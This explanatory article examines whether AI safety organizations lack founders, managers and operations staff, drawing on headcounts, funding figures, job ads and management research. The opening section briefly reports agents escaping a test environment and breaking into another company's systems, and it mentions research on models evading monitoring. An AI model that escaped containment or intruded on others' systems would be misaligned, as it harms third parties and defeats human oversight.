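# The shortage of founders, managers and operations staff in AI safety organizations

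## What is said to be missing, and from what field?

AI safety is the work of reducing severe risks from artificial intelligence, such as a system escaping human control or helping its users mount a large cyberattack. It includes technical research on how to test, understand and constrain AI models, as well as non-technical work on laws, company policies and public debate. Many people in AI safety believe that the field has more would-be researchers than its organizations can employ, because too few people can start those organizations, manage them and keep them running.

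### The field and its size

An AI safety organization is a nonprofit, company, university group or public body whose main work is reducing these risks. The large AI developers also have their own safety teams. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures what AI systems can do without human help, studies whether they can evade monitoring, and publishes risk assessments. Redwood Research, another nonprofit, works on AI control, which covers methods that keep a system from doing damage even if it tries to. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called in both nonprofits. According to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

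The latest count with a published list behind it comes from McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. McAleese looked for organizations with Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated how many full-time equivalents (part-time posts added together into full ones) each devoted to safety. The total for September 2025 was about 1,100: 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. The same author's estimate for 2022 had been 300 and 100. Sorting the technical list by employer gives roughly this picture:

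| Employer | Full-time equivalents | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits and independent researchers | 260 | METR 31, Apart Research 30, MATS 20 |
| University groups | 130 | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, David Krueger's group 15 |
| Safety teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | 90 | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30 |
| Smaller companies | 70 | Goodfire 29, Conjecture 10 |
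| Government bodies | 50 | UK AI Security Institute 50 |

More than half of the active groups have five people or fewer, and only five groups have thirty or more. The largest on the non-technical list are the European AI Office, with 50 people, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), with 40.

Readers who worked at the listed organizations said some figures were too low and others too high. One from the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, rather than the 10 listed, and noted that the list omitted Chinese groups and academics who do safety research without calling it that. Another, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 people belonged in the count. Overall, the list probably leaves out more people than it wrongly includes. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts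 Don’t*, estimated that the people working on safety at the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. Olson meant this as a criticism, but a full airliner would hold several times the 90 people on McAleese's list.

There is no equally thorough estimate for 2026. In May, a forum commenter used McAleese's growth rates to project a total of about 1,400 people. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, replied that this was probably too low, again because it left out company and university staff. The exchange took place in the comments on Muehlhauser (2026), *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post by a colleague of the grantmaker.

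The count does not show how many people are managers or operations staff, because it sorts people by organization and does not list their jobs. The technical research groups include MATS, which trains researchers, and Constellation, which runs a shared workspace, so the 600 include an unknown number of people who do no research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) reviews public information about hiring in the field and lists a reliable headcount that includes operators and leaders among the things nobody has published.

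Companies fund their own safety teams and governments fund their own institutes, but the nonprofits rely mainly on philanthropy, most of it from Coefficient Giving. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the online charitable grants platform Manifund, puts Coefficient's AI safety grants at $409 million in 2025, about 70% of the total from the funders it lists. That total counts some money twice because it passes from one funder to another. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose fortune is from Facebook. The next largest funders were Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, at $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money came from Jaan Tallinn, at $35 million.

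A nonprofit may depend on one large grant or on many. Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. The research nonprofit FAR.AI received its 2025 commitments from at least five funders (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). METR is funded by foundations, pooled funds and individuals, but refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. Much more money may be coming. TNW reports a forecast that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes.

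Most newcomers enter through a fellowship, a paid training programme that lasts some months. Applicants usually choose among projects that established researchers have proposed, and those accepted work on one under the proposer's guidance. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* describes applicants reading mentor pages for one project after another. Most of the programmes on cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) say that they require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning. But many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, by Żurek's count.

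Even so, Żurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as McAleese found in the whole field a year earlier. Some of them will have attended more than one programme, and not all want a job in AI safety. Far fewer people are training for other kinds of work. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, cites an estimate by two organizations that train people for the field. They put the 2026 total at around 2,000 research fellows and around 300 fellows of all other kinds combined.

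### Who does what in a nonprofit of twelve

Suppose a nonprofit of twelve people studies whether AI models can hide what they are doing from the software that monitors them. The person who founded it three years ago is now its executive director. A founder is responsible for an organization's strategy, money and first hires, so this one raises money from funders, reports to the board, and decides whether the group should take on a second line of research.

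Six of the twelve are researchers, who design and run the experiments. A head of research, who is both a manager and a scientist, chooses the questions they pursue and judges whether the results hold up.

A research manager works alongside the head of research and meets each researcher every week to agree on the next steps. If a researcher has been waiting ten days for computing time, the research manager finds out why and gets it for them. The job requires enough knowledge to follow the projects, but someone else can set the scientific direction. Żurek points out that a good research manager need not be a great researcher.

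The other three are operations staff. The first keeps the accounts, runs the payroll and deals with lawyers, specialist work that people in the field call hard ops. The second runs hiring rounds and a summer programme for visiting fellows. This work, known as soft ops, requires what hiring managers call context, or knowledge of AI safety's ideas, organizations and disputes. According to Żurek, organizations can typically hire for hard ops from outside the AI safety community but often have to hire for soft ops from within it. The third, the head of operations, supervises the other two, finds the office space and decides which internal systems the group needs before it grows.

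The head of operations is both a manager and a member of the operations staff, and the founder manages people too. This overlap makes the evidence harder to interpret. Sources often group "senior management and operations" together, or refer to "generalists", a loose term in the field for managers, operations staff, programme managers and recruiters. An organization that reports it cannot find a chief operating officer may be short of managers, operations staff, or people who are both. In a group of five, these are hardly separate jobs, and the founder does most of them in between research.

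### Three claims and a conclusion

The complaint about missing organizers contains three claims, and different people make them.

The first reported shortage is of people to found AI safety organizations. Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of new projects needed to be started, including a credible scorecard of AI companies, and called available founders "another bottleneck". In the same footnote, he said that grantmakers can find more founders by spending more time looking. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind, a call for founders. Manifund reports that it offers from $200,000 to get started to more than $200 million for a large expansion.

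The second claim is that too few people can manage. 80,000 Hours says the field has many people early in their careers and few seasoned managers, and that experienced staff sometimes manage others because someone has to. Muehlhauser gives the example of Coefficient, which can take on only so many junior people before it needs more experienced managers to supervise them.

The third claim concerns operations staff. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people responded when it advertised at the same time for someone to help run the fellowship. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* combines the second and third claims, relying on two surveys of employers to argue that a lack of senior managers and operational leaders already limits the growth of AI safety organizations.

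People conclude from these claims that AI safety organizations employ fewer researchers than the available money and the number of capable applicants would allow. Żurek suggests that hiring one good head of operations might allow an organization to take on several more researchers.

Each of the three claims can be true without the other two. If founders are plentiful but managers are scarce, the field fills with groups of five that never grow to fifteen. The 2025 list looks rather like that, but so would any list made up mostly of organizations only a few years old. If founders are scarce, established and well-managed groups may still absorb both the money and the people. A field with enough managers can also be short of operations staff, in which case researchers lose research time to administrative work such as invoicing, though this need not reduce the number of research posts.

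The conclusion needs its own evidence, because other things can limit the number of research jobs. Muehlhauser mainly argues that the field has too few grantmakers to vet proposals and create new ones, so money goes unspent for another year. By contrast, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that METR could raise the money to become many times larger than its 35 people but could not find the staff, with salaries on offer of up to $503,000. *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview by 金融界, makes clear that Barnes meant researchers. A better head of operations might help METR recruit them, but the interview provides evidence of a shortage of senior researchers and little evidence about organizers.

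### What would count as a shortage

A job that stays unfilled for a long time at a fair salary is good evidence of a shortage. The salary matters because, as 80,000 Hours concedes, experienced managers and operators may find better-paid work outside AI safety. If a nonprofit offers a chief operating officer half of what the same person earns elsewhere and nobody suitable applies, the low salary may be the reason.

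Growth plans that an organization abandons because it can't find a leader are even better evidence, since they connect the lack of a leader to research jobs that were never created. 80,000 Hours knows of one AI safety nonprofit that intends to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. The plan by itself shows only that the nonprofit wants to grow. If it had the money to keep hiring but stopped at 50 because it couldn't find anyone to run a second team, that would clearly be a shortage of managers. Muehlhauser reports something similar for grantmakers, saying that Coefficient routinely ends its hiring rounds with fewer hires than it had planned.

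Vacancy counts can also understate the shortage. Żurek observes that when a leader leaves and no successor turns up, a researcher may take over out of duty. This fills the post, but the organization loses a researcher and may gain a poor manager.

The number of applicants is weak evidence for or against a shortage. Żurek heard that many openings for generalists attract hundreds of people, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Suitable people may be scarce, or employers may ask for too much, as several readers of Muehlhauser's post suspected. The writer Scott Alexander described a pattern in which organizations plead for people, thousands apply, and the organizations reject them all. Another commenter argued that an employer who rejects even one qualified candidate for lack of "fit" has no shortage. That goes too far, because fit can include something the job needs. But if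 organizations that relaxed their requirements did just as well, it would mean that the people they needed had already been applying.

Complaints are the weakest evidence of a shortage. Most of the public ones come from employers who are recruiting or from advisers who steer people towards these careers, and Muehlhauser's post was a job advertisement. Such people know the field well and may be right, but they lose nothing by overstating the shortage. Żurek found that every post about a shortage of founders relied on anecdote or on reasoning from vague information, and knew of no incubator (a programme that helps people start organizations) that had reported a lack of promising founders.

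## How could too few organizers limit the number of researchers employed?

An AI safety organization can employ a researcher only if someone has time to hire, supervise and pay them. Someone has to write the advertisement, read the applications and interview the best candidates. If 500 people apply and each application takes ten minutes, reading them all once takes 83 hours. After the researcher starts, someone has to agree on a project with them and notice when the work has stalled. Someone also has to win the grant that pays the salary, report to the funder and run the payroll. In a small organization, the founder does most of this work. When the founder has no time left, the organization stops growing, even if it has money and good applicants.

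The economist Edith Penrose made a similar argument about companies in 1959, which Tan and Mahoney (2007) summarize in *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries*. A firm can grow only as fast as its experienced managers can plan and carry out the growth. It cannot simply hire more of them, because their value lies in knowing how that particular firm works, and newcomers learn this by working beside them. Teaching newcomers takes time from managers who are already busy with the expansion, so a firm that grows quickly in one period tends to stall in the next. Economists call this the Penrose effect.

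Tan and Mahoney describe the earlier evidence for the effect as supportive but not robust, and its strength varied with the kind of firm and the kind of expansion. Their own study followed Japanese manufacturers that entered the United States between 1978 and 1990. Firms that sent more of their own staff at the start were more likely to keep growing, as expected if newcomers need experienced people to learn from. Although a manufacturer is very different from a twelve-person nonprofit, the argument requires only that experienced people in both have too little time.

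### A director with forty hours

Consider an invented research group whose director works 40 hours a week. Administration takes up 20 of those hours, and each researcher needs 3 hours of the director's guidance. The other 20 hours are enough for 6 researchers, with 2 hours to spare. The director then hires an operations head, who takes over 15 hours of the administration. That leaves 35 hours for guidance, enough for 11 researchers. As a formula:

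researchers = (director's hours − hours of administration) ÷ hours of guidance per researcher, rounded down

Żurek's suggestion that one good head of operations might make room for several more researchers is presumably based on similar reasoning. The gain depends on how much administration the director was doing. If administration had taken only 8 hours a week and the operations head had removed 6 of them, the group could have grown from 10 researchers to 12.

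The example also leaves out the time the director must spend managing the new operations head. If that takes 3 hours a week, the number of researchers falls from 11 to 10. In the first months, if the director spends 10 hours a week training the operations head and has not yet handed over any work, only 10 hours are left for research, enough to guide 3 people properly. This is the Penrose effect on a small scale, and it may be why an overworked director keeps putting off a hire that would help.

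Directors who hand off work also won't necessarily spend the freed time on researchers. A chief of staff told 80,000 Hours that taking over a hiring round and some public communications had let their chief executive concentrate on urgent strategic questions. That may well have been the best use of the time, but it would not by itself have created a research job.

In some groups, hiring an operations head would not increase the number of researchers. If the budget is $1.5 million a year and every employee other than the director costs $250,000, the group can employ either six researchers or five and an operations head. A group with plenty of money also gains no researchers if nobody suitable applies for the new research posts. And in many groups the director does not guide the research. If a head of research does that, has no administration to hand over and is already fully occupied with six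 people, then freeing the director's time leaves the limit at six, and the group needs a second senior scientist to raise it.

A group can employ only as many suitable researchers as it can find, supervise and pay. The lowest of these three limits is the binding constraint, which means that raising it would increase output most, while raising the others would do little. The binding constraint can change from one hire to the next. For example, a group that grows from 6 researchers to 11 may run out of money.

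The need for managers probably changes with an organization's size as well. MATS, the training programme, interviewed 31 people in the field for *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024). Groups with fewer than 10 staff mostly wanted people who could run experiments, while growing groups of 10 to 30 also gave priority to managers and communicators. The hypothetical director reaches the limit at a similar point. If a shortage of managers is holding the field back, the clearest signs should appear in groups of about this size, since a group of four can usually manage itself.

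### Enlarging old organizations or founding new ones

Żurek points out that the field can grow in only two ways, by enlarging existing organizations or by founding new ones. A simple calculation with made-up growth and survival rates compares the two. If organizations with a total of 1,100 staff grow by 25% in a year, they add 275 posts. If founders start twenty organizations and half survive with eight staff each, the new organizations add 80 posts. Perhaps half of the posts in each case would be for researchers.

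On these figures, managers matter more than founders in the short run. Each attempt to found an organization creates four jobs on average, counting the failures. Raising the growth of existing organizations from 25% to 30% would create 55 more jobs, about the same as fourteen extra attempts. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), a post by Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, made a similar objection. The commenter wrote that anyone who only wanted a bigger field could send people to Anthropic, Google DeepMind or FAR.AI, which can hire many people, but expected the results to be bad in many cases. Kidd replied that a great founder would do more for the field by starting a new research organization or training programme.

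The comparison changes if one or two of the new organizations become large. If two of the ten survivors reach 50 staff and the other eight stay at eight, the new organizations add 164 posts instead of 80. If one reaches 200 and the other nine stay at eight, they add 272, almost as many as the existing organizations.

Real organizations do differ this much in size, though none of the new ones is anywhere near 200 people. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese's count, includes 30 technical groups founded between 2023 and September 2025, with about 240 staff in total, or an average of eight. But half of the groups have three people or fewer, while four (the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Goodfire and Apollo Research) employ more than half of the staff. The list includes hardly any groups that have closed, so it probably misses those that failed early, and the average across all groups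 started would be lower.

The same list suggests that 25% annual growth is too high an estimate for existing organizations. That figure is close to the 21% a year that McAleese estimated for technical staff and to the rate Kidd gives for the number of working researchers, but both of those rates include new organizations. Technical groups founded before 2023 had about 380 staff in 2025, while McAleese estimated that the whole technical field had 300 in 2022. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the older groups added about 80 people in three years and the newer ones about 240. The split is very rough, because the two counts used different lists of organizations and new groups take some of their staff from old ones. Even so, it suggests that founders matter considerably more than the simple arithmetic implies.

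Penrose's argument may be one reason for this. Two studies reviewed by Tan and Mahoney found that American firms grew faster through franchises than by opening their own outlets, which put more strain on their managers. A founder is in some ways like a franchisee, bringing management time that no existing organization has to supply. EA Funds, a charity that pools donations and makes grants, made a similar argument in 2026 when it launched a fund for early-stage AI projects. It said that only organizations able to hire people and run projects can put money to use, and that the field has too few of them.

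A new organization that grows to thirty people needs managers and operations staff, so more founders would raise the demand for managers within a few years.

### Other explanations and what each predicts

Economists face a similar problem when they ask why a country's economy is not growing, because a poor country usually lacks many things at once. The Growth Lab at Harvard uses a series of tests to find the binding constraint, which it expects to be scarce and therefore expensive. Ricardo Hausmann, one of the three economists who developed the method, argues in a passage quoted in *What do people make of growth diagnostics* that each set of constraints should produce its own symptoms, as different illnesses do. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, by Santos and Hani, uses the approach to test whether a lack of skilled people is holding an economy back.

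The table applies the same idea to research jobs in AI safety. The explanations differ most over what extra money would do (last column), which matters because funders expect to have much more to give.

| If the main limit is | we would expect to see | and more money alone would bring |
|---|---|---|
| Managers and operations staff | Directors of funded groups spending their weeks on administration; research hiring picking up after a senior operator or manager arrives | Unspent grants and higher pay for managers |
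| Founders | Promising projects that funders would pay for and nobody starts | Few good proposals for new organizations |
| Money | Groups turning away people they want to hire, and cutting staff when a grant ends | More research hires within months |
| Research supervisors | Senior research posts staying open; little change after an operations hire | Higher pay for the same senior researchers |
| Good ideas | Groups with money and supervisors choosing to stay small; new projects that repeat old ones | More repetition |
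| Hiring standards | Rejected applicants doing well in similar jobs; groups that relax their requirements doing no worse | Little change in the number of hires |

Research groups can be short of money even while funders are looking for somewhere to spend it, because the funders may be holding it back. Kidd writes that grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organizations, partly out of concern that the field would lose quality if it grew too fast. A better test of whether money limits hiring than the size of unspent funds is what a group does after its grant arrives. Kairos, which runs training programmes and supports university groups, had three staff in January 2026 and has since raised $50 million. It had chosen programmes that cost little for each extra participant, which would have suited an organization short of either money or managers. If Kairos now hires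 quickly, money was probably the main limit.

A shortage of research supervisors can lead to high hiring standards, so it is hard to tell which of the two limits employment. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that organizations are so selective because supervision is scarce. In the invented group, a junior researcher who needed 6 hours of guidance a week would take the place of two who needed 3 each, so the director could reasonably turn down a capable applicant. High standards are a separate limit only if employers reject people who would have needed no more help than those they hire. MATS Research also found that internal rules on headcount kept some larger organizations from growing when they clearly had the capacity. Extra management would not have created posts there until someone changed the rules.

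Kidd thinks there are plenty of research ideas, and lists AI control and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) among the lines of research that could take on more people. Another commenter replied that MATS had moved its trainees onto easy, useless problems. If that commenter is right, the number of research jobs could rise a great deal without reducing any risk, so it would be the wrong measure of progress.

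Kairos and Constellation took the strongest position in 2026, when they announced a training programme for generalists. They called generalists the binding constraint and wrote that the field was short of people, not funding or ideas. Their main reason is that generalists are harder to find than researchers. But an input can be hard to find without being the one that limits output. For example, a group may struggle to find an operations head when its output is limited by its head of research's lack of time. Kairos and Constellation also argue for training organizers because they believe the field now gets less from each additional researcher, especially outside the top 10%. But a shortage of good ideas would also reduce what each additional researcher contributes.

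At first sight, organizers do not seem to be the scarcest people in the field by the Growth Lab's price test. If they were, employers should be bidding up their pay. But Żurek reports that technical posts typically pay better than field-building work, and that leading an organization is often no better rewarded than doing research in one. Either organizers are less scarce than researchers, or nonprofits are slow to raise salaries for work they have traditionally paid less for. Employers could help settle this by raising their offers and seeing whether suitable people then apply.

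## What do managers and operations staff do in a research organization?

In 2025, two AI safety nonprofits, SaferAI and FAR.AI, each advertised for a Chief Operating Officer. SaferAI wanted someone to raise the organization's money and lead its hiring, while FAR.AI wanted someone to direct three departments, each with its own head. Because the same title can cover such different work, the decisions a person makes are a better guide to what they do.

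### The posts and their decisions

A chief operating officer (COO) helps the other leaders set strategy and then decides how the organization will carry it out. These decisions include who manages whom, how to run hiring rounds and how to set salaries. One expert told 80,000 Hours that the job resembles strategy consulting, except that the COO stays to put the advice into practice.

In spring 2026 LawAI, a think tank that studies the legal problems AI creates, advertised one vacancy at two levels, director of operations or COO. A director of operations would lead the operations team, draw up budgets and settle who has authority over which decisions. A COO would also coordinate the executives, perhaps manage other directors, and run the organization from day to day so that its head could concentrate on strategy. At either level, the new hire would work out LawAI's runway, the time until its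 money runs out at its current rate of spending. For example, a group that has $3 million and spends $200,000 a month has a runway of 15 months. Hiring four people at $250,000 a year each would cut that to less than 11 months, so before hiring them someone has to judge whether the next grant will arrive in time.

A chief of staff works for one executive and often makes decisions in that person's name. The Center for AI Safety's *Chief of Staff* (2026) would run the weekly executive meeting, control what reaches the president, settle disagreements between team leaders and decide on the president's behalf when necessary. The centre wanted to be able to operate without its president for two weeks or more at a time. Other chiefs of staff take over one part of the executive's work, such as managing certain employees. Active Site, a nonprofit for AI and biosecurity research, has a job closer to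 project management for its first *Chief of Staff*, who gives each priority an owner and a timeline and coordinates the launch of new studies.

A recruiting lead decides whom to approach and how to test them. FAR.AI's *Recruiter* handles five to eight openings at a time, helps managers define success in each job, and searches for candidates when a post is hard to fill. Recruiters can also help other organizations by referring strong runners-up to them.

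A programme manager designs a fellowship, workshop or other programme, chooses the criteria for judging it, and runs it. For its winter 2023–24 round, for example, MATS added seven weekly discussion groups on AI strategy, which participants attended unless they opted out. When 51% of participants said afterwards that they would have preferred fewer groups, MATS planned to let people opt in instead. It had also lengthened the closing symposium from one day to two, so that nobody had to choose between simultaneous talks.

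Finance and legal staff make sure that the organization can lawfully receive and spend its money. FAR.AI's *Business Operations Manager* (2024) combined most of this work in one job, which covered monthly financial reports, bills, purchasing rules, and regular contact with the accountant and lawyers. The manager also supported projects that had FAR.AI as their fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives money and handles administration for a project without its own legal entity. Someone in this position may have to tell a researcher that a grant for one project cannot pay for another.

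### Hard ops and soft ops

People who think only soft ops, such as running programmes, requires knowledge of AI safety usually argue that the rules of hard ops, such as finance and law, come from outside the field. Payroll tax works the same way at a research nonprofit as at a museum, so an experienced accountant already knows most of the job. But someone who chooses mentors for a fellowship has to judge which researchers do good work and which topics already have enough people, and even a well-organized newcomer could get this wrong.

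80,000 Hours gives a similar reason for wanting this knowledge in senior roles. Teams that think humanity could go extinct within ten years will probably spend money differently from an ordinary charity, and anyone who stands in for the director needs to understand that reasoning. Busy staff have little time to teach it. Well-defined jobs, such as building HR or IT systems, usually require less of this knowledge.

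In practice many jobs, including a COO's, involve both kinds of work. Preparing a budget is hard ops, but deciding whether to keep two years of funding in reserve or spend it now depends partly on how soon one expects dangerous AI. FAR.AI still told applicants for its *Chief Operating Officer* role that they need not have worked in AI or research, and listed exposure to AI safety only as an advantage. The new COO would work directly with two co-founders, who could supply that knowledge. An organization may therefore need some of its leaders to have context, but not every senior operator.

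### From five people to a hundred

A founder with four colleagues can do most of this work alone, but coordination gets harder much faster than headcount grows. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, which is 10 pairs for 5 people, 435 for 30 and 4,950 for 100. Nobody in a group of 30 can keep track of all those conversations, so the group needs written procedures, regular meetings and people whose job includes passing information on.

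Supervision creates a second difficulty. Suppose nobody can manage more than six people well. A founder can then run an organization of seven alone. Adding one layer of managers raises the limit to 43 people (1 + 6 + 36), so an organization of 100 needs a second layer. Some managers then manage only other managers, and the founder no longer hears directly from most researchers.

Job advertisements from the nonprofit FAR.AI show how it divided up work as it grew. In 2022, it had six staff, and its executives and their colleagues had been sharing the administrative work. *Operations Manager* (2022) describes a manager who would take over all of this work, then automate, delegate or outsource as much of it as possible.

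| Staff at the time | Post | Main work | Annual pay offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | *Operations Manager* | Hiring, contracts, expenses, equipment, travel | $75,000–140,000 |
| 14 | *Business Operations Manager* | Budgets, accounts, legal compliance, written procedures | $80,000–140,000 |
| About 30 | *Chief Operating Officer* | Finance, staffing and business operations, with a budget above $10 million | $175,000–250,000 |
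| More than 40 | *Recruiter* | Five to eight openings at a time | $110,000–140,000 |

The table leaves out some posts. FAR.AI already had a COO when it had 14 staff. The COO was a co-founder who later prepared to become president and hand over operations. A few months after hiring for the business operations manager, FAR.AI hired for its first *Operations Generalist* (2024), a post that included HR work. At around 30 people, it had a head of finance and also wanted a *Finance Analyst*. At 40, it sought a *Head of People* to prepare for 75 or more staff in several countries.

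Most of this work already existed when FAR.AI had six people. Recruitment was the first duty listed for its operations manager in 2022, but the nonprofit had grown to more than 40 people before it hired an in-house recruiter. As the organization grew, each kind of work increased until one part of somebody's job became a full-time post. LawAI expected its director of operations to manage the same change by turning a team of generalists into specialists.

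The field has little experience of running 100-person organizations, since no group on McAleese's 2025 list had more than 50 people. 80,000 Hours suggests that a strong candidate for a senior operations post might have seen an employer grow from a handful of people to 30, or from 30 to 100. These probably prepare people for different jobs. The COO of a small team may personally run a hiring round or an event, while the COO of a larger one may hire a director of operations and other managers to oversee such work.

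Some problems start well before an organization reaches 30 people. An operations specialist who is new to AI safety but has spent 12 years setting up nonprofits in other sectors describes four common mistakes in the first year. Founders put off appointing a board and agreeing on who decides what until a funder or a conflict forces them to. They postpone basic legal and financial work, without which an organization may be unable to take money or employ people lawfully. They have no regular meetings that connect different kinds of work, so all coordination goes through them. And they hire to fill the most visible gap, when a researcher turned founder might gain more from someone to run operations.

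The specialist has not seen these mistakes at an AI safety organization, and small groups can avoid some of them. FAR.AI began under a fiscal sponsor that took on part of the legal and financial burden. Under this arrangement, it could hire its first operations manager only as a contractor. The advice about hiring order matters most for founders who spend much of the week on administration, like the director with forty hours.

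### A research manager's week

MATS has published more about research management than any other employer covered here. Its early programmes offered participants, whom it calls scholars, optional sessions on planning, productivity and careers. Scholars with the same mentor might meet with different staff, which made shared problems hard to spot.

In autumn 2023, a MATS coordinator in London and Ethan Perez, one of the mentors, tried requiring each of Perez's scholars to meet weekly with a member of staff. The staff member asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, whether the scholar needed more computing power and what feedback they had for Perez. Perez then received a written summary, which he told MATS provided almost all the value of a personal check-in. MATS made this arrangement its main form of support in the following programme.

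*About my Job* describes Cameron Holmes's work as a MATS manager in London in 2025. Holmes, who had previously managed technical products in finance, met each scholar for about 30 minutes a week to review progress, discuss the next experiments and prepare for the meeting with the mentor. Follow-up, such as commenting on a draft, condensing notes for the mentor or arranging access to computing, took about another hour per scholar. Another MATS manager puts the number of scholars at roughly six, which would make about nine hours a week.

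Holmes spent much of the remaining time on other work for MATS, including planning events, setting up a catering system and looking for a new office. After becoming a senior research manager, Holmes also supervised other research managers. According to MATS's *Senior Research Manager*, people in that post start with a team of three or four. Programmes with enough research managers therefore need people to manage them.

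Research managers' workload differs greatly between programmes. Räuker and Futerman, who worked on the Existential Risk Alliance's 2023 fellowship in Cambridge, listed the weekly hours that its research managers spent on each task. The hours add up to between 1.5 and 4.5 per fellow, including informal conversations, so ten fellows could take 15 to 45 hours a week. A contract job described in *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* covers five research groups at once, each with a mentor and three or four trainees. A manager with that many people can presumably give each much less attention.

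### Research management and scientific supervision

At MATS, scientific supervision is mainly the mentor's job. *Advice for budding research managers/coaches after 6 months at MATS*, written by a research manager, describes a strict division of work. By default, the mentor and the participant meet for 30 minutes a week and discuss only the research, while the manager helps with everything else, including conflicts with colleagues and poor sleep. Mentors were more involved in winter 2023–24, when the median participant reported communicating with their mentor for two hours a week.

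A head of research with 18 hours a week for supervision can supervise six researchers who each need three hours. If a research manager can take over one of those three hours, the head of research can supervise nine. At Holmes's hour and a half per person, the research manager would spend about 14 hours a week on all nine. But if only 15 minutes of the three hours concern planning and logistics, the head of research can still supervise only six. The number of research jobs that a research manager makes possible therefore depends on how much of the supervisor's work is scientific.

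Holmes found that a manager can often help without understanding a project in depth, by asking about priorities, collaborators and uncertainties. After talking to Ryan Kidd of MATS, 80,000 Hours reported in *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) that project managers and executive coaches can become excellent research managers. However, research managers writing for MATS Research insist that a friendly and supportive person also needs a technical background. When MATS asked mentors in winter 2023–24 which skills their research managers could develop, 40% suggested more research experience. Holmes also warns that too much support and too little criticism early in a project can leave a scholar running uninformative experiments, and spotting these usually requires some knowledge of the subject.

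Most of the fellows in Cambridge found it considerably more useful to discuss the substance of their work with their mentors than with their research managers, but for some, the research manager's knowledge profoundly shaped the project. MATS found that its research managers helped more during a four-month extension in 2024 than in the main programme, largely because the mentors were less involved. Research managers become more useful when supervisors have less time, but they probably also need to know more science, which is a difficulty for organizations with too few supervisors.

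Outside fellowships, some employers combine managing people with guiding their research. A San Francisco listing on the Effective Altruism *Opportunities Board*, with a salary of $170,000 to $260,000, requires the research manager to guide the technical direction. FAR.AI, by contrast, described its *Head of Engineering Research* as mainly a management post and a poor fit for anyone who wanted to lead a research direction. Räuker and Futerman point out that managers of permanent staff also have to keep them satisfied for years and fit their work into a shared agenda, whereas a fellowship usually ends after 8 to 12 weeks.

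MATS has tried to measure how much its research managers help. In winter 2023–24, scholars estimated that research managers had helped them accomplish 14% more on average, with a median of 10%. Mentors estimated their own gain at 12% on average, also with a median of 10%. The median scholar reported 10 extra productive hours over 10 weeks, and the median mentor reported 4.

Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, later cited an average estimate of 18% from scholars. Filan reasoned that a manager with about six scholars therefore adds roughly as much as one more scholar would. With the earlier median of 10%, the gain would be 0.6 of a scholar. Filan thought the numbers could plausibly, but not obviously, be taken at face value. They are guesses about what would have happened without help, and MATS had no comparison group.

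All the mentors who answered said they could have provided some of the value of research management themselves, but 57% said they would probably not have spent the time. Only 7% of scholars thought their mentor would probably or certainly have given them better support. Research management therefore seems to have given many scholars help they would otherwise have gone without.

Research management probably did not create many extra places at MATS that winter. Most mentors had asked for more scholars than MATS gave them, so mentors' time was not limiting the number of places. MATS expected that with more money, mentors would be more likely to have as many scholars as they could handle, and a research manager would then let each of them take more.

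### Evidence from Indian weaving mills

The best evidence that better management raises output comes from factories. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants of Indian textile firms and compared them with other plants. The experiment covered 28 plants in 17 firms, according to a later study of the same mills, *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018). The firms had about 300 employees each. All the plants had their management assessed, but only the chosen ones received several months of help in acting on the assessment. Without that help, firms typically did not adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings and clearly defined responsibilities.

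Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. The Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, reports that quality defects fell by about a third, output rose by 9.4% and annual profits rose by about $325,000. The consultants charged half their usual rate, which came to $75,000 per treated plant. When the researchers returned in 2017, the treated plants had dropped about half of the new practices but still performed better than the others.

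The better management practices in the trial also led firms to open more plants within three years. The researchers thought a lack of managers' time had kept well-run firms from expanding enough to drive out badly run ones, which fits Penrose's argument about the limits to a firm's growth.

The 17% figure is unlikely to apply directly to research. A mill can count its defective cloth every day, but a research group may not know for years whether an experiment was worth running. The mills were also about 25 times as large as a twelve-person nonprofit, and in other studies, smaller firms that received lighter consulting dropped the new practices over three years. The trial tested better methods, not more managers, so it supports training existing managers at least as much as recruiting new ones. If ten researchers became 17% more productive, their group would gain the equivalent of 1.7 researchers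 without adding any jobs.

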